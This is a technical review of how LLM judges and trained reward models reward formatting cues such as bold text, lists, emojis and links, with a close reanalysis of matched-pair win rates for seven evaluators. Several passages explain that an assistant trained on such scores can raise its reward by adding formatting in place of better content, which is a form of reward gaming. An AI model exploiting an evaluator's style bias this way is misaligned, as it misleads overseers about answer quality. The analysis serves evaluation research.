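# How style and formatting distort LLM judges and trained preference models

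## How the evaluators work, and when a preference for style is a distortion

Developers of AI chat assistants often need to know which of two answers to the same request is better. Asking people is slow and expensive, so developers give most of this work to other models. An *evaluator* is any model that scores or ranks answers. Some evaluators are *LLM judges*, general-purpose large language models (LLMs) that a developer prompts, without further training, to score or compare answers. Others are *trained preference models*, whose weights a developer has fitted to preference or rating data, typically records of which of two answers a person or another model chose.

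LLM judges and trained preference models both sometimes favour an answer for its presentation. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis in GPT-4 and in highly ranked open preference models, and human raters shared some of them. People may like a list for good reasons, so a preference they share with an evaluator may not be a distortion. Judging which kind of evaluator is more distorted therefore requires knowing how each one reaches a verdict and what counts as a distortion.

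LLM judges are the usual choice for benchmarks of open-ended chat, such as AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Trained preference models are used mainly in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Preference models are also used in best-of-n sampling, where the assistant writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists filtering synthetic training data as another use. LLM judges can affect training too, though, because many developers use them to create preference data, and a preference model trained on that data can learn the judge's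 formatting preferences.

### LLM judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of LLM judges. In its pairwise set-up, the prompt contains the user's question, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. The judge writes a brief explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer from 1 to 10. For mathematics and similar questions, the prompt can also include a reference solution. The default pairwise prompt includes instructions to disregard length, order and the assistants' names, but none about formatting.

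Telling a judge to disregard order does not ensure that it will. Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question by calling GPT-3.5 twice, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. These models date from 2023, and the test was hard because the answers differed so little apart from their order. But experiments on style create the same difficulty, since the two answers share all their content. The cautious remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, count a win only when the same answer wins both times, and treat inconsistent verdicts as ties. In a large experiment, random ordering also works, since the effect of position averages out.

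Single-answer grading has no order effects, but it produces many ties. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had the model GLM 5.2 grade the factual accuracy of 256,634 answers from 0 to 10, and about 40% received a 10. With grades this coarse, a good answer and the same answer with some phrases in bold will often get the same mark, even if the judge slightly prefers one of them.

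An LLM judge has not been trained to judge, but it has usually been trained with RLHF. Zheng and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect its verdicts to resemble human ones, and in their tests GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. RLHF could also give a judge human tastes in formatting.

### Bradley-Terry reward models

The most common trained preference model takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. To build a *Bradley-Terry reward model*, a developer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into one number, the reward $r(x,y)$. The difference between two rewards sets the probability that one answer is preferred:

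$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training uses pairs in which someone chose answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, and minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.69 when the two rewards are equal. It falls towards zero as the chosen answer's reward rises above the rejected answer's, and grows as it drops below. The formula does not include the reason for the choice, so if chosen answers in the data contain more bold text than rejected ones, a model can reduce its loss by rewarding bold text, even if no one chose an answer for that reason.

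Lambert points out that only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. A preference for formatting is therefore naturally described as a bonus added to the reward. If two answers have the same content and each earns a reward of 2.0, the model assigns each a 50% probability of being preferred. If putting the key phrases of one answer in bold adds 0.5 to its reward, the probability for that answer rises to $\sigma(0.5) = 1/(1+e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.62$.

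When the plain answer is better, the result depends on how much better it is. In the table below, the content advantage is how much higher the better answer's reward is when neither answer has bold text.

| Content advantage of the better answer | Preference for it, both plain | Preference for it, rival in bold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 62% |
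| 2.0 | 88% | 82% |

The bonus overturns every content advantage smaller than 0.5. A bold answer therefore beats a better plain one whenever the model would have favoured the better answer with less than 62% probability if both were plain. When the difference in quality is large, the better answer still wins, but by a smaller margin.

Even a 62% preference can have a large effect, because most uses of a reward model discard the probability. Best-of-n sampling takes the highest-scoring answer, so among answers with equal content it will always pick a bold one, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.005. Reinforcement learning can magnify a small bonus too. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *RRC*, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each and divides by the standard deviation. If eight answers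 have the same content and four are in bold, the bold ones come out at +1 and the plain ones at −1. This is true for a bonus of either 0.5 or 0.005, because the division removes the scale. In practice, differences in content dilute the effect, but on prompts where the assistant's answers are all about equally good, formatting can supply most of the training signal.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) observe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that even a small change in wording gives a reward model a sequence it has probably never seen in training, so the model has to generalise. They suggest that this helps explain why minor surface changes can shift rewards substantially.

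### Pairwise and generative models

A *pairwise preference model* reads two answers together and outputs the probability that one is better. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built one by fine-tuning a language model to read a prompt with responses A and B and output the letter of the preferred response. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two letters, the preference for A is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. They randomised the order of the responses in the training data to counter position bias. Because such a model doesn't score each answer separately, the effect of bold text can depend on the other answer. Bold might help a lot against a plain answer but not at all against one with headings.

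Dong and colleagues also provide a rare comparison of different kinds of evaluator built on one base model, Llama-3 8B Instruct. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test that asks evaluators to pick the better of two answers, the model scored 73.5% when prompted, 86.4% as a Bradley-Terry reward model and 94.7% as a pairwise model fitted to the same data. On the "Chat Hard" part, the scores were 44.3%, 65.1% and 65.8%. These scores measure accuracy, not style, but sharing a base model makes the kinds of evaluator easier to compare. Comparing GPT-4 as a judge with an 8-billion-parameter reward model changes the model's size, maker and training data as well as the kind of evaluator.

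A *generative reward model* is a language model trained to write its verdict, often after a critique of both answers. Lambert treats generative reward models and LLM judges under one heading, and both take a prompt and return a written judgment. They differ in whether their weights have been fitted to preference data.

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, so researchers have to convert the written verdict into a number. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compares each new answer with a reference answer and uses the probability that the model picks the new one, averaged over both orders of presentation. This works less well when the model reasons in writing before it decides. *RRC* (Wang and colleagues) reports that the probability of the verdict then often collapses and stops being useful as a graded score. *RRC* instead counts how many rival answers each answer beats, and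 takes a majority vote over repeated runs to make the verdicts more stable. Even then the verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This cannot happen with a Bradley-Terry model, because it ranks answers by giving each one a single score.

### ArmoRM, a multi-head reward model

A *multi-head reward model* scores several attributes separately and combines them into one number. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), is a recurring example in research on style. They froze a Llama-3 8B Bradley-Terry reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained and fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs on top. Each output, or head, predicts a rating from an existing dataset. The heads include helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from HelpSteer;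 truthfulness and honesty from UltraFeedback; safety from BeaverTails; and the style and readability of code. The raters differ between heads, since about 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. The researchers rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 before fitting the layer.

A second component, the gating network, sets how much each head counts. It receives only the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It should put weight on safety when a question invites dangerous advice, and on helpfulness and correctness when the prompt is a mathematics problem. Because the weights depend only on the prompt, two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights. Bold text in an answer can therefore affect the total only by changing what the heads predict.

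The researchers found that most heads correlated strongly with verbosity. With no negative weights available, the gating network could not cancel this out, so they corrected each head's score $r_i$ before combining them:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad R = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'.$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the rank correlation between the corrected score and the verbosity score was zero across the UltraFeedback data. They then trained the gating network with the Bradley-Terry loss on $\beta R$, where $\beta$ is a learned scaling factor.

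The correction removes only an average association with the verbosity rating over one dataset, so the wordier answer in a single pair can still gain. The procedure has no equivalent correction for bold text, lists or links. The heads also use features inherited from a Bradley-Terry model, and if that model had come to encode bold text as a sign of quality, a linear layer could pick up that signal again. Zhang and colleagues later found a strong preference for bold text in ArmoRM.

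ArmoRM also shows why a bonus of 0.5 has no meaning without a scale. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for examining the internals of reward models, gives average score gaps between paired answers of 4 to 10 units for a Skywork reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A bonus of 0.5 is therefore at most an eighth of the average gap in the Skywork model, but 5 to 25 times the average gap in ArmoRM. Much of this difference comes from the units. ArmoRM's scaling factor $\beta$ started at 100, and if it stayed near there, ArmoRM's gaps correspond to about 2 to 10 units on the Bradley-Terry scale. Comparing raw bonuses between reward models requires this kind of conversion first.

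### The implicit reward of a DPO model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chat assistant on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The result writes answers for users, but it can also serve as an evaluator. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A parameter $\beta$, unrelated to ArmoRM's, sets how strongly departures from the reference count against the model. The best possible model $\pi$ for that goal has a known form:

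$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ sums over all possible answers, which takes too much computation in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from another's. This leaves the log-ratio, called the *implicit reward*. DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the assistant directly.

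In a model of this kind, a formatting bonus measures how training changed the model's own writing. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 for bold text means that the odds of writing the bold version over the plain one are $e^{5}$, or about 148, times what they were in the reference model. Modest changes at many tokens can produce a ratio this large, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

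The log-ratio also depends on the choice of reference model. Rafailov and colleagues normally use the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning, just before DPO. Zhang and colleagues, who tested the DPO model Zephyr, call the reference model its "base model". If they meant the model before supervised fine-tuning, their log-ratio also reflects formatting habits learned during supervised fine-tuning.

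### Style cues, matched pairs and ties

A *style cue* is a feature of presentation, such as bold text, a list, a link or an opening "Certainly", that can change while the content stays the same. To isolate its effect, researchers build *matched pairs*, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in a single style cue. Some cues carry a little content, so a pair can't always differ in style alone. Removing a link, for example, also removes the address of a source.

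The standard measure is the *cue win rate*, the share of matched pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with the cue, with each tie counting as half. An evaluator that ignores the cue should score near 50%, but strong order effects can also pull the rate toward 50% and hide a strong preference for style. For example, an LLM judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% when the experimenter shows each pair in both orders and counts inconsistent verdicts as ties. If GPT-4's 35% rate of inconsistent verdicts on near-identical answers carried over to matched pairs, its cue win rate could not exceed 82.5%, even if all its consistent verdicts favored the version with the cue.

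Reward models almost never produce ties, because their scores have many decimal places, so even a tiny bonus for a cue gives it a win rate of 100% if the bonus is constant. Win rates can also hide differences between evaluators. If ties count as half a win, a judge that calls 80% of pairs a tie and prefers the cue in the other 20% has a cue win rate of 60%. A reward model that prefers the cue in 60% of pairs and the plain version in 40% has the same rate, although the judge never preferred the plain version. To tell these cases apart, one needs separate counts of wins, ties and losses, and for a reward model the size of the bonus too.

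### An even split or the human baseline

Zhang and colleagues consider an evaluator unbiased if it favours each of two answers about half the time when the answers are identical except for the cue. They need no human raters for this standard, but they do assume that presentation has no value of its own.

The alternative is to compare the evaluator with people. The *human baseline* is how often people shown the same pairs prefer the version with the cue. On this view, an evaluator's preference is distorted if it chooses that version more or less often than people do. Lambert describes training on human preferences as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so an evaluator that ignored style would miss much of what such training is for.

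Instructions for resetting a router in eight steps could be written as a paragraph or, in the same words, as a numbered list. The list is easier to follow while handling the router, so suppose 70% of people prefer it. An evaluator with a cue win rate of 50% passes the even-split test but falls 20 points short of the human baseline. An evaluator at 70% matches the human baseline but fails the even-split test by 20 points, and one at 90% fails both tests. The even split suits a benchmark that claims to measure knowledge or correctness, where using a numbered list shouldn't raise the score. The human baseline is better for predicting which answer users will like.

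*WorldPM* (2025), a study of how preference models improve with scale, measured how well its models predicted preference labels with and without a statistical adjustment for style. The gap between the two results grew with more data and larger models, which the paper attributes to the models' weakening preference for style. A preference model that favors formatting less can therefore score lower on raw agreement with annotators who like formatting.

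Matching people's preferences is also not enough to make an evaluator safe as a training reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that even if some format preferences are intrinsic to people, they can cause trouble, because adding formatting is easier for an assistant in training than improving its content. The 70% preference for a list of router steps doesn't show whether people want lists in a letter of condolence, but an assistant trained to raise its score may put them there anyway.

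Another weakness of the human baseline is that it averages over people who disagree. Fradkin and colleagues analysed 128,317 votes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Users valued accuracy most, but their tastes in features such as tables and length varied widely. A system that chose among ten models' answers using only the prompt won 54% of simulated comparisons against the best single model. It won 65% when it also used the individual user's tastes.

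When people disagree, an evaluator that overshoots the human baseline can still agree with individual readers more often than one that matches it. Suppose the 70–30 split over the router steps held for every pair in an experiment. An evaluator that always chose the list would have a cue win rate of 100%, 30 points too high, but would agree with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time. One that chose the list at random in 70% of pairs would match the baseline but agree with that reader only 58% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated Bradley-Terry model would score the list higher in every pair, because it would give the list a bonus of 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% probability that a reader prefers it. A fair comparison between a reward model and people therefore uses the model's probabilities, since counting which version scored higher tends to make the model look more distorted than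 it is.

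## Removing one style cue at a time: six cues, seven evaluators

Zhang and colleagues gave the same matched pairs to one LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and six trained preference models. They measured how often each evaluator preferred the version with bold text, a list, an emoji, an exclamation mark, a link or an affirmative opening such as "Sure". GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six cues. Most of the trained models favoured some and penalised others, but a trained model had the strongest preferences on average.

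All seven evaluators date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones now exist, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The test is still useful for comparing kinds of evaluator, because four of the trained models are closely related, and comparing them partly controls for size and training data.

### Making the pairs

The prompts came from real conversations on Arena. Seven open chat models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, among them Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, generated the answers. For each cue, Zhang and colleagues picked answers that already contained it and deleted it, which left two versions of the same answer. They made 200 pairs per cue, so each evaluator judged 1,200 pairs. They counted a tie as half a win.

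Every pair therefore starts from an answer in which a model itself had used the cue. Many of the lists probably appear where a list makes sense, and readers might prefer them too. The researchers did not show these pairs to people, so the test has no human baseline.

Deleting cues also means that the plain version is always the edited one. Removing the link from "For details, see [link]" leaves a broken sentence, which an evaluator could reject for that reason alone. In describing the test, Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they made the deletions or whether they checked them. Clumsy edits would raise the win rates of versions with cues, so they could explain part of a high rate but not a rate below 50%.

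The paper's appendix illustrates each cue with answers by two different models, so most of the examples differ in more than the cue. In the cleanest example, for bold text, a user asks for the category of a news headline about a Banksy exhibition, and both models answer "Arts & Culture", one of them in bold. In the example for lists, a user asks for five countries that start with S, and a numbered list wins against a single comma-separated line. For emojis, two models write a Twitter biography for an architect, and the winning one contains an emoji. For exclamation marks, "Sure, I can help with that!" beats a calmer offer of help, and both answers then ask what product the user wants to advertise.

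In the affirmative example, which uses the five countries again, the preferred answer begins "Sure, here are five countries" and the other begins "Here are 5 countries". Deleting "Sure" from the preferred answer would give a nearly perfect matched pair, because the word adds no information about countries.

Links are harder to treat as pure style. In the appendix, a user asks for sentences from sources such as the *Guardian* or *Forbes* that contain the words "There are great options". The preferred answer offers two quotations with linked sources, while the other declines to reproduce text from those publications. An evaluator could prefer the first answer simply because it attempts the task. Even when two answers differ only in a link, a working link lets the reader check a claim, so deleting it makes the answer less useful. A link invented by a small model makes the answer worse, and an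 evaluator would be right to penalise it. The win rates for links can't separate these cases.

### Win rates for the six cues

The table gives the cue win rates in per cent. The last column gives the average distance of each evaluator's six rates from 50, whether above or below.

| Evaluator | Kind | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening | Mean distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
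| Skywork-Critic | Generative | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 | 34.8 |
| Pairwise model | Pairwise | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX | Bradley-Terry | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 24.1 |
| OffsetBias-RM | Bradley-Terry | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 | 21.2 |
| ArmoRM | Multi-head | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 | 18.9 |
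| Zephyr | DPO model | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 | 15.8 |

For Zephyr's implicit reward, the paper links the reference model to the version after supervised fine-tuning, so these rates reflect what DPO itself changed.

Zhang and colleagues mostly reserve the word "bias" for rates above 50%. They write that FsfairX shows bias on every cue except emojis and exclamation marks, where it scored 15% and 28.5%. But the 15% rate means that FsfairX preferred the version without the emoji in 85% of pairs, although the content was the same. By the even-split standard, this is as much a distortion as a rate of 85%. A plain average of the six rates hides such distortions because rates below 50% offset rates above it. ArmoRM's average is 48.9%, which looks almost neutral, yet it chose the bold version 98% of the time and the version with a link only 27% of the time.

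An assistant trained on an evaluator's scores can also pick up the evaluator's aversions. Zhang and colleagues counted cues in the answers of Gemma 2 9B before and after preference training with ArmoRM as the reward model. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the share of answers with bold text rose from 86.9% to 90.9%, while the share with exclamation marks fell from 50.0% to 31.4%. Links fell from 2.1% to 1.0% and affirmative openings from 0.75% to 0.12%. All four changes match the direction of ArmoRM's win rates. However, this is a single before-and-after comparison, and training changed more than the formatting, so ArmoRM's preferences may not be the whole cause. The falls in links and affirmative openings also involve only a handful of answers.

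With 200 pairs, the rate for an evaluator that chose at random would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/200}$, or about 3.5 percentage points, and would fall within about 7 points of 50 in 95% of experiments. Of the 42 rates in the table, 38 lie further from 50 than that. The exceptions are ArmoRM on lists and emojis, the pairwise model on affirmative openings, and Zephyr on lists. In the last column, a random evaluator would show a mean distance of about 3 points, and the reward models' means have a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points either way. Noise could easily explain the gap between FsfairX and OffsetBias-RM in that column, but not the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and ArmoRM.

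Some of the published percentages conflict with the appendix's counts of wins and ties, which imply 71% rather than 75.75% for GPT-4 Turbo on lists, 98.75% rather than 99.25% for Skywork-Critic on bold text, and 82% rather than 50% for Zephyr on lists. The first two differences change little. But with 82% for lists, Zephyr's mean distance would rise to 21.2, and Zephyr would no longer be the least distorted of the seven evaluators.

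### Ties and the size of a preference

FsfairX, OffsetBias-RM, ArmoRM and Zephyr give each answer a numerical score, and none of them produced a tie. The other three evaluators often did. The next table shows the percentage of wins, ties and losses they gave the version with the cue.

| Cue | GPT-4 Turbo | Pairwise model | Skywork-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 80 / 19 / 1 | 95.5 / 3 / 1.5 | 98.5 / 0.5 / 1 |
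| List | 44.5 / 53 / 2.5 | 91 / 5 / 4 | 82 / 13.5 / 4.5 |
| Emoji | 73.5 / 26.5 / 0 | 48.5 / 44 / 7.5 | 95.5 / 3.5 / 1 |
| Exclamation mark | 62.5 / 36 / 1.5 | 53.5 / 21.5 / 25 | 71.5 / 12.5 / 16 |
| Link | 74.5 / 25.5 / 0 | 80.5 / 8.5 / 11 | 50.5 / 49 / 0.5 |
| Affirmative opening | 78 / 21.5 / 0.5 | 12.5 / 70.5 / 17 | 75.5 / 19 / 5.5 |

The paper lists Skywork-Critic's losses as 6% for exclamation marks and 9.5% for links, but wins, ties and losses then add up to 90% and 109%. The table here uses 16% and 0.5%, which bring both totals to 100%. Neither change affects the win rates, which depend only on wins and ties.

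By these counts, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the plain version in 11 of 1,200 pairs and called 363 ties. Its cue win rates therefore vary almost entirely with how often it called a tie. The rate was lowest for lists because more than half of those pairs were ties. The plain version won only 2.5% of list pairs.

Which evaluator looks worst depends on how ties are counted. With ties excluded, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the cue in 98% of the remaining pairs on average. Its mean distance from 50 rises to about 48, compared with 44 for Skywork-Critic and 32 for the pairwise model. But a tie is arguably the correct verdict on two answers with the same content. GPT-4 Turbo declared a tie in 30% of pairs, more often than any other evaluator in the test, and the four scalar models never did.

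Zhang and colleagues do not explain in their description of the test how GPT-4 Turbo's ties arose. The judge might have declared a tie, given both answers the same score, or picked a different answer when the order changed. Declared ties would suggest that the cue often had no effect on its verdict. But if the ties came from contradictory verdicts, position effects could be masking an even stronger preference for style.

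People also often vote for a tie. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties as well as wins and losses, found that 29.4% of the human votes in a dataset of Arena conversations were ties. Those users were comparing answers from different models, and they might well choose ties more often on matched pairs.

The scalar models produced no ties, but they may have scored some pairs almost equally. For a Bradley-Terry model, a pair could count as a tie when the predicted preference is between 45% and 55%, meaning the scores differ by less than 0.2. Zhang and colleagues report which version scored higher in these pairs but not by how much, so readers can't make this adjustment or tell how large a score bonus produced ArmoRM's 98% on bold text.

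Rates near 50% are ambiguous for the same reason. The pairwise model scored 47.75% on affirmative openings because 70.5% of its verdicts were ties, so it had no preference in most pairs. ArmoRM scored 50.5% on lists but had no ties. Removing a list raised its score in about half the pairs and lowered it in the rest. These changes may have been negligible, or ArmoRM may strongly favor lists for some prompts and penalize them for others.

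The paper gives two examples in which formatting reversed a verdict, and they offer some evidence of how large the effect is. In the first, a user asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers reach the correct length of about 148.5 metres. GPT-4 preferred answer B, which has more formal notation, to answer A. When the researchers put parts of answer A in bold, GPT-4 preferred A, so the bold text outweighed whatever advantage GPT-4 had found in B.

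In the second example, the question is what the last word at the end of the world will be and who will say it. Answer A gives several scenarios, including one in which a scientist says "Oops". Answer B draws on the Book of Revelation and Dostoevsky. GPT-4 preferred B until the researchers turned A's scenarios into a numbered list with bold headings.

Zhang and colleagues present both examples as cases of weaker content beating stronger content. The shadow example supports this poorly, since both answers are correct and B's supposed advantage is largely presentation. In the other example, B's advantage is partly a matter of taste. Still, the examples show that GPT-4's preference for formatting could outweigh a difference that GPT-4 had treated as meaningful. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected them as illustrations.

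### Four related models

FsfairX is a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B. Comparing it with ArmoRM, the pairwise model and OffsetBias-RM is useful because all three share its base model, and in some cases much more.

ArmoRM adds scoring layers to a frozen Bradley-Terry model that is apparently FsfairX itself. The preference for bold text barely changed, at 95.5% for FsfairX and 98% for ArmoRM. But the rate for emojis rose from 15% to 55%, while links fell from 64.5% to 27% and affirmative openings from 59.5% to 28.5%. If the two models do share a body, they have the same internal features, and the new layers were enough to turn a preference for links into an aversion. The new layers were also trained on new data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having many heads.

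The pairwise model is a better test of the evaluator's form if it was trained on the same data as FsfairX, which it probably was. Zhang and colleagues describe a collection of 700,000 preference pairs that developers have used to train both Bradley-Terry and pairwise models, and they name it as FsfairX's training data. FsfairX also has the same RewardBench scores on Chat Hard and reasoning as the Bradley-Terry model that Dong and colleagues compared with their own pairwise model. The match isn't certain, because Dong and colleagues used two mixtures of data, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which one was used to train the pairwise model they tested.

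If the data match, changing the form of the evaluator had a large effect. The two models agree on bold text, but the rate for lists is 68.5% for FsfairX and 93.5% for the pairwise model. The rates are 15% and 70.5% for emojis, and 28.5% and 64.25% for exclamation marks, so the models lean in opposite directions on both cues. The pairwise model's rate for links is also 20 points higher. On affirmative openings, it is closer to neutral than FsfairX. Both models were trained on preference data, so these results don't show whether an LLM judge would be more or less distorted than a trained model of the same size.

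In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) tried to correct other weaknesses in a reward model, producing OffsetBias-RM. They collected cases in which evaluators preferred a wrong answer because it was longer, cited specific details or had some other attractive feature, and sorted them into six types, none of which concerns bold text or lists. They then built 8,504 training pairs, using GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to write rejected answers that read well but contained a serious error.

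Park and colleagues made OffsetBias-RM by first training a new reward model from Llama 3 8B Instruct on those 8,504 pairs and 71,500 of the pairs already used to train FsfairX. They then merged its weights equally with those of FsfairX. They did this instead of training FsfairX further because further training can make a finished reward model forget what it has learned. Zhang and colleagues simplify this process when they describe OffsetBias-RM as a fine-tuned version of FsfairX.

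The merged model was more accurate on most tests. Its overall RewardBench score rose from 85.8% to 89.8%, and its Chat Hard score from 65.1% to 80.7%. On test cases where the wrong answer was much longer than the right one, accuracy doubled from 41.2% to 82.4%. Yet the formatting preferences moved in different directions:

| Cue | FsfairX | OffsetBias-RM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95.5 | 77.5 | −18 |
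| List | 68.5 | 84 | +15.5 |
| Emoji | 15 | 28 | +13 |
| Exclamation mark | 28.5 | 38 | +9.5 |
| Link | 64.5 | 62 | −2.5 |
| Affirmative opening | 59.5 | 30.5 | −29 |

Zhang and colleagues point to the worse result for lists, but the largest change is for affirmative openings, where a mild preference became a clear aversion. Park and colleagues had warned that a dataset of counterexamples can introduce a bias in the opposite direction. GPT-4 wrote most of their rejected answers, so the model may have learned to give lower scores to habits typical of GPT-4, such as opening with "Sure". That doesn't explain the increased preference for lists, which GPT-4 also uses often. Park and colleagues did not train and merge a comparison model without the 8,504 new pairs, so it is unclear which changes came from those pairs and which from retraining or merging.

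### Does the kind of evaluator explain the differences?

GPT-4 Turbo's mean distance of 34.8 is higher than that of five of the six trained models. But it is the only LLM judge in the test, so its size, maker or training data could explain the difference. The sixth trained model, Skywork-Critic, has 8 billion parameters and a slightly higher mean distance, so a model can have strong formatting preferences without being large or prompted.

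The results line up better with whether an evaluator reads both answers together or one at a time. The pairwise model and Skywork-Critic read them together, as did GPT-4 Turbo if Zhang and colleagues used the usual pairwise prompt. These three evaluators have the highest mean distances, and 17 of their 18 cue win rates are above 50%. The four scalar models read one answer at a time, and only 12 of their 24 rates are above 50%.

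A possible reason is that a matched pair makes the cue unusually prominent for an evaluator that compares both versions. The versions are otherwise the same, so unless the evaluator declares a tie, the cue is almost the only basis for a choice. A scalar model scores each version separately, without this contrast. In ordinary use, answers differ in many ways, and the cue might matter less to an evaluator that compares them directly. The large gap between FsfairX and the pairwise model fits this explanation, but three evaluators of one type and four of the other, several of them related, are too few to establish it.

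The evaluators rank differently on Park and colleagues' own 80-case benchmark, which tests whether they can recognize that an attractive answer is wrong. Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted as a judge, was right 51.2% of the time, about as often as guessing. FsfairX, trained from the same base model, reached 71.3%. GPT-4o, prompted without further training, reached 86.9%, ahead of every trained evaluator tested. The errors in these cases are hidden behind length or apparent detail rather than formatting, so the results don't contradict the cue win rates. But they do show that it would be misleading to treat GPT-4 Turbo's results as typical of LLM judges.

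### The same cues in preference data

Trained models might learn their style preferences from the data, so Zhang and colleagues counted cues in four datasets of preference pairs. Each table cell gives the percentage of preferred answers with the cue, then the percentage of unpreferred answers with it. The last row instead gives the average length in words.

| Cue | People (Arena) | GPT-4 (AlpacaEval) | GPT-4 (UltraFeedback) | Mixed labels (RLHFlow) |
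|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.61 / 4.54 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 3.15 / 2.62 | 2.40 / 1.74 |
| List | 38.84 / 31.67 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 14.99 / 10.77 |
| Emoji | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.61 |
| Exclamation mark | 18.52 / 15.77 | 23.34 / 21.84 | 22.50 / 23.96 | 15.41 / 15.93 |
| Link | 1.20 / 1.08 | 1.58 / 1.32 | 3.17 / 2.32 | 2.15 / 1.89 |
| Affirmative opening | 7.30 / 6.45 | 10.08 / 9.11 | 10.94 / 11.73 | 5.58 / 5.19 |
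| Length | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 | 167 / 140 |

The difference between people and GPT-4 is clearest for bold text. Among pairs where only one answer had bold text, people chose that answer at least 63% of the time ($7.61/(7.61+4.54) \approx 0.63$). This is a minimum because the table does not show how many pairs had bold text in both answers, and any such overlap would raise the figure. The minimum for GPT-4 is 72% on AlpacaEval but 55% on UltraFeedback. For lists, the minimum is between 55% and 57% in all three datasets.

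In the human data, emojis and links were both slightly more common in the answers that people preferred. Emojis, for example, appeared in about 364 preferred answers and 309 unpreferred ones. The differences are small enough that chance could plausibly explain them, but they give no sign that people dislike either cue, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that people do not share GPT-4's taste for emojis and links. They also conclude that GPT-4 typically has stronger preferences than people, but for exclamation marks, the gap between preferred and unpreferred answers is larger in the human data than in either GPT-4 dataset, and in UltraFeedback it is reversed.

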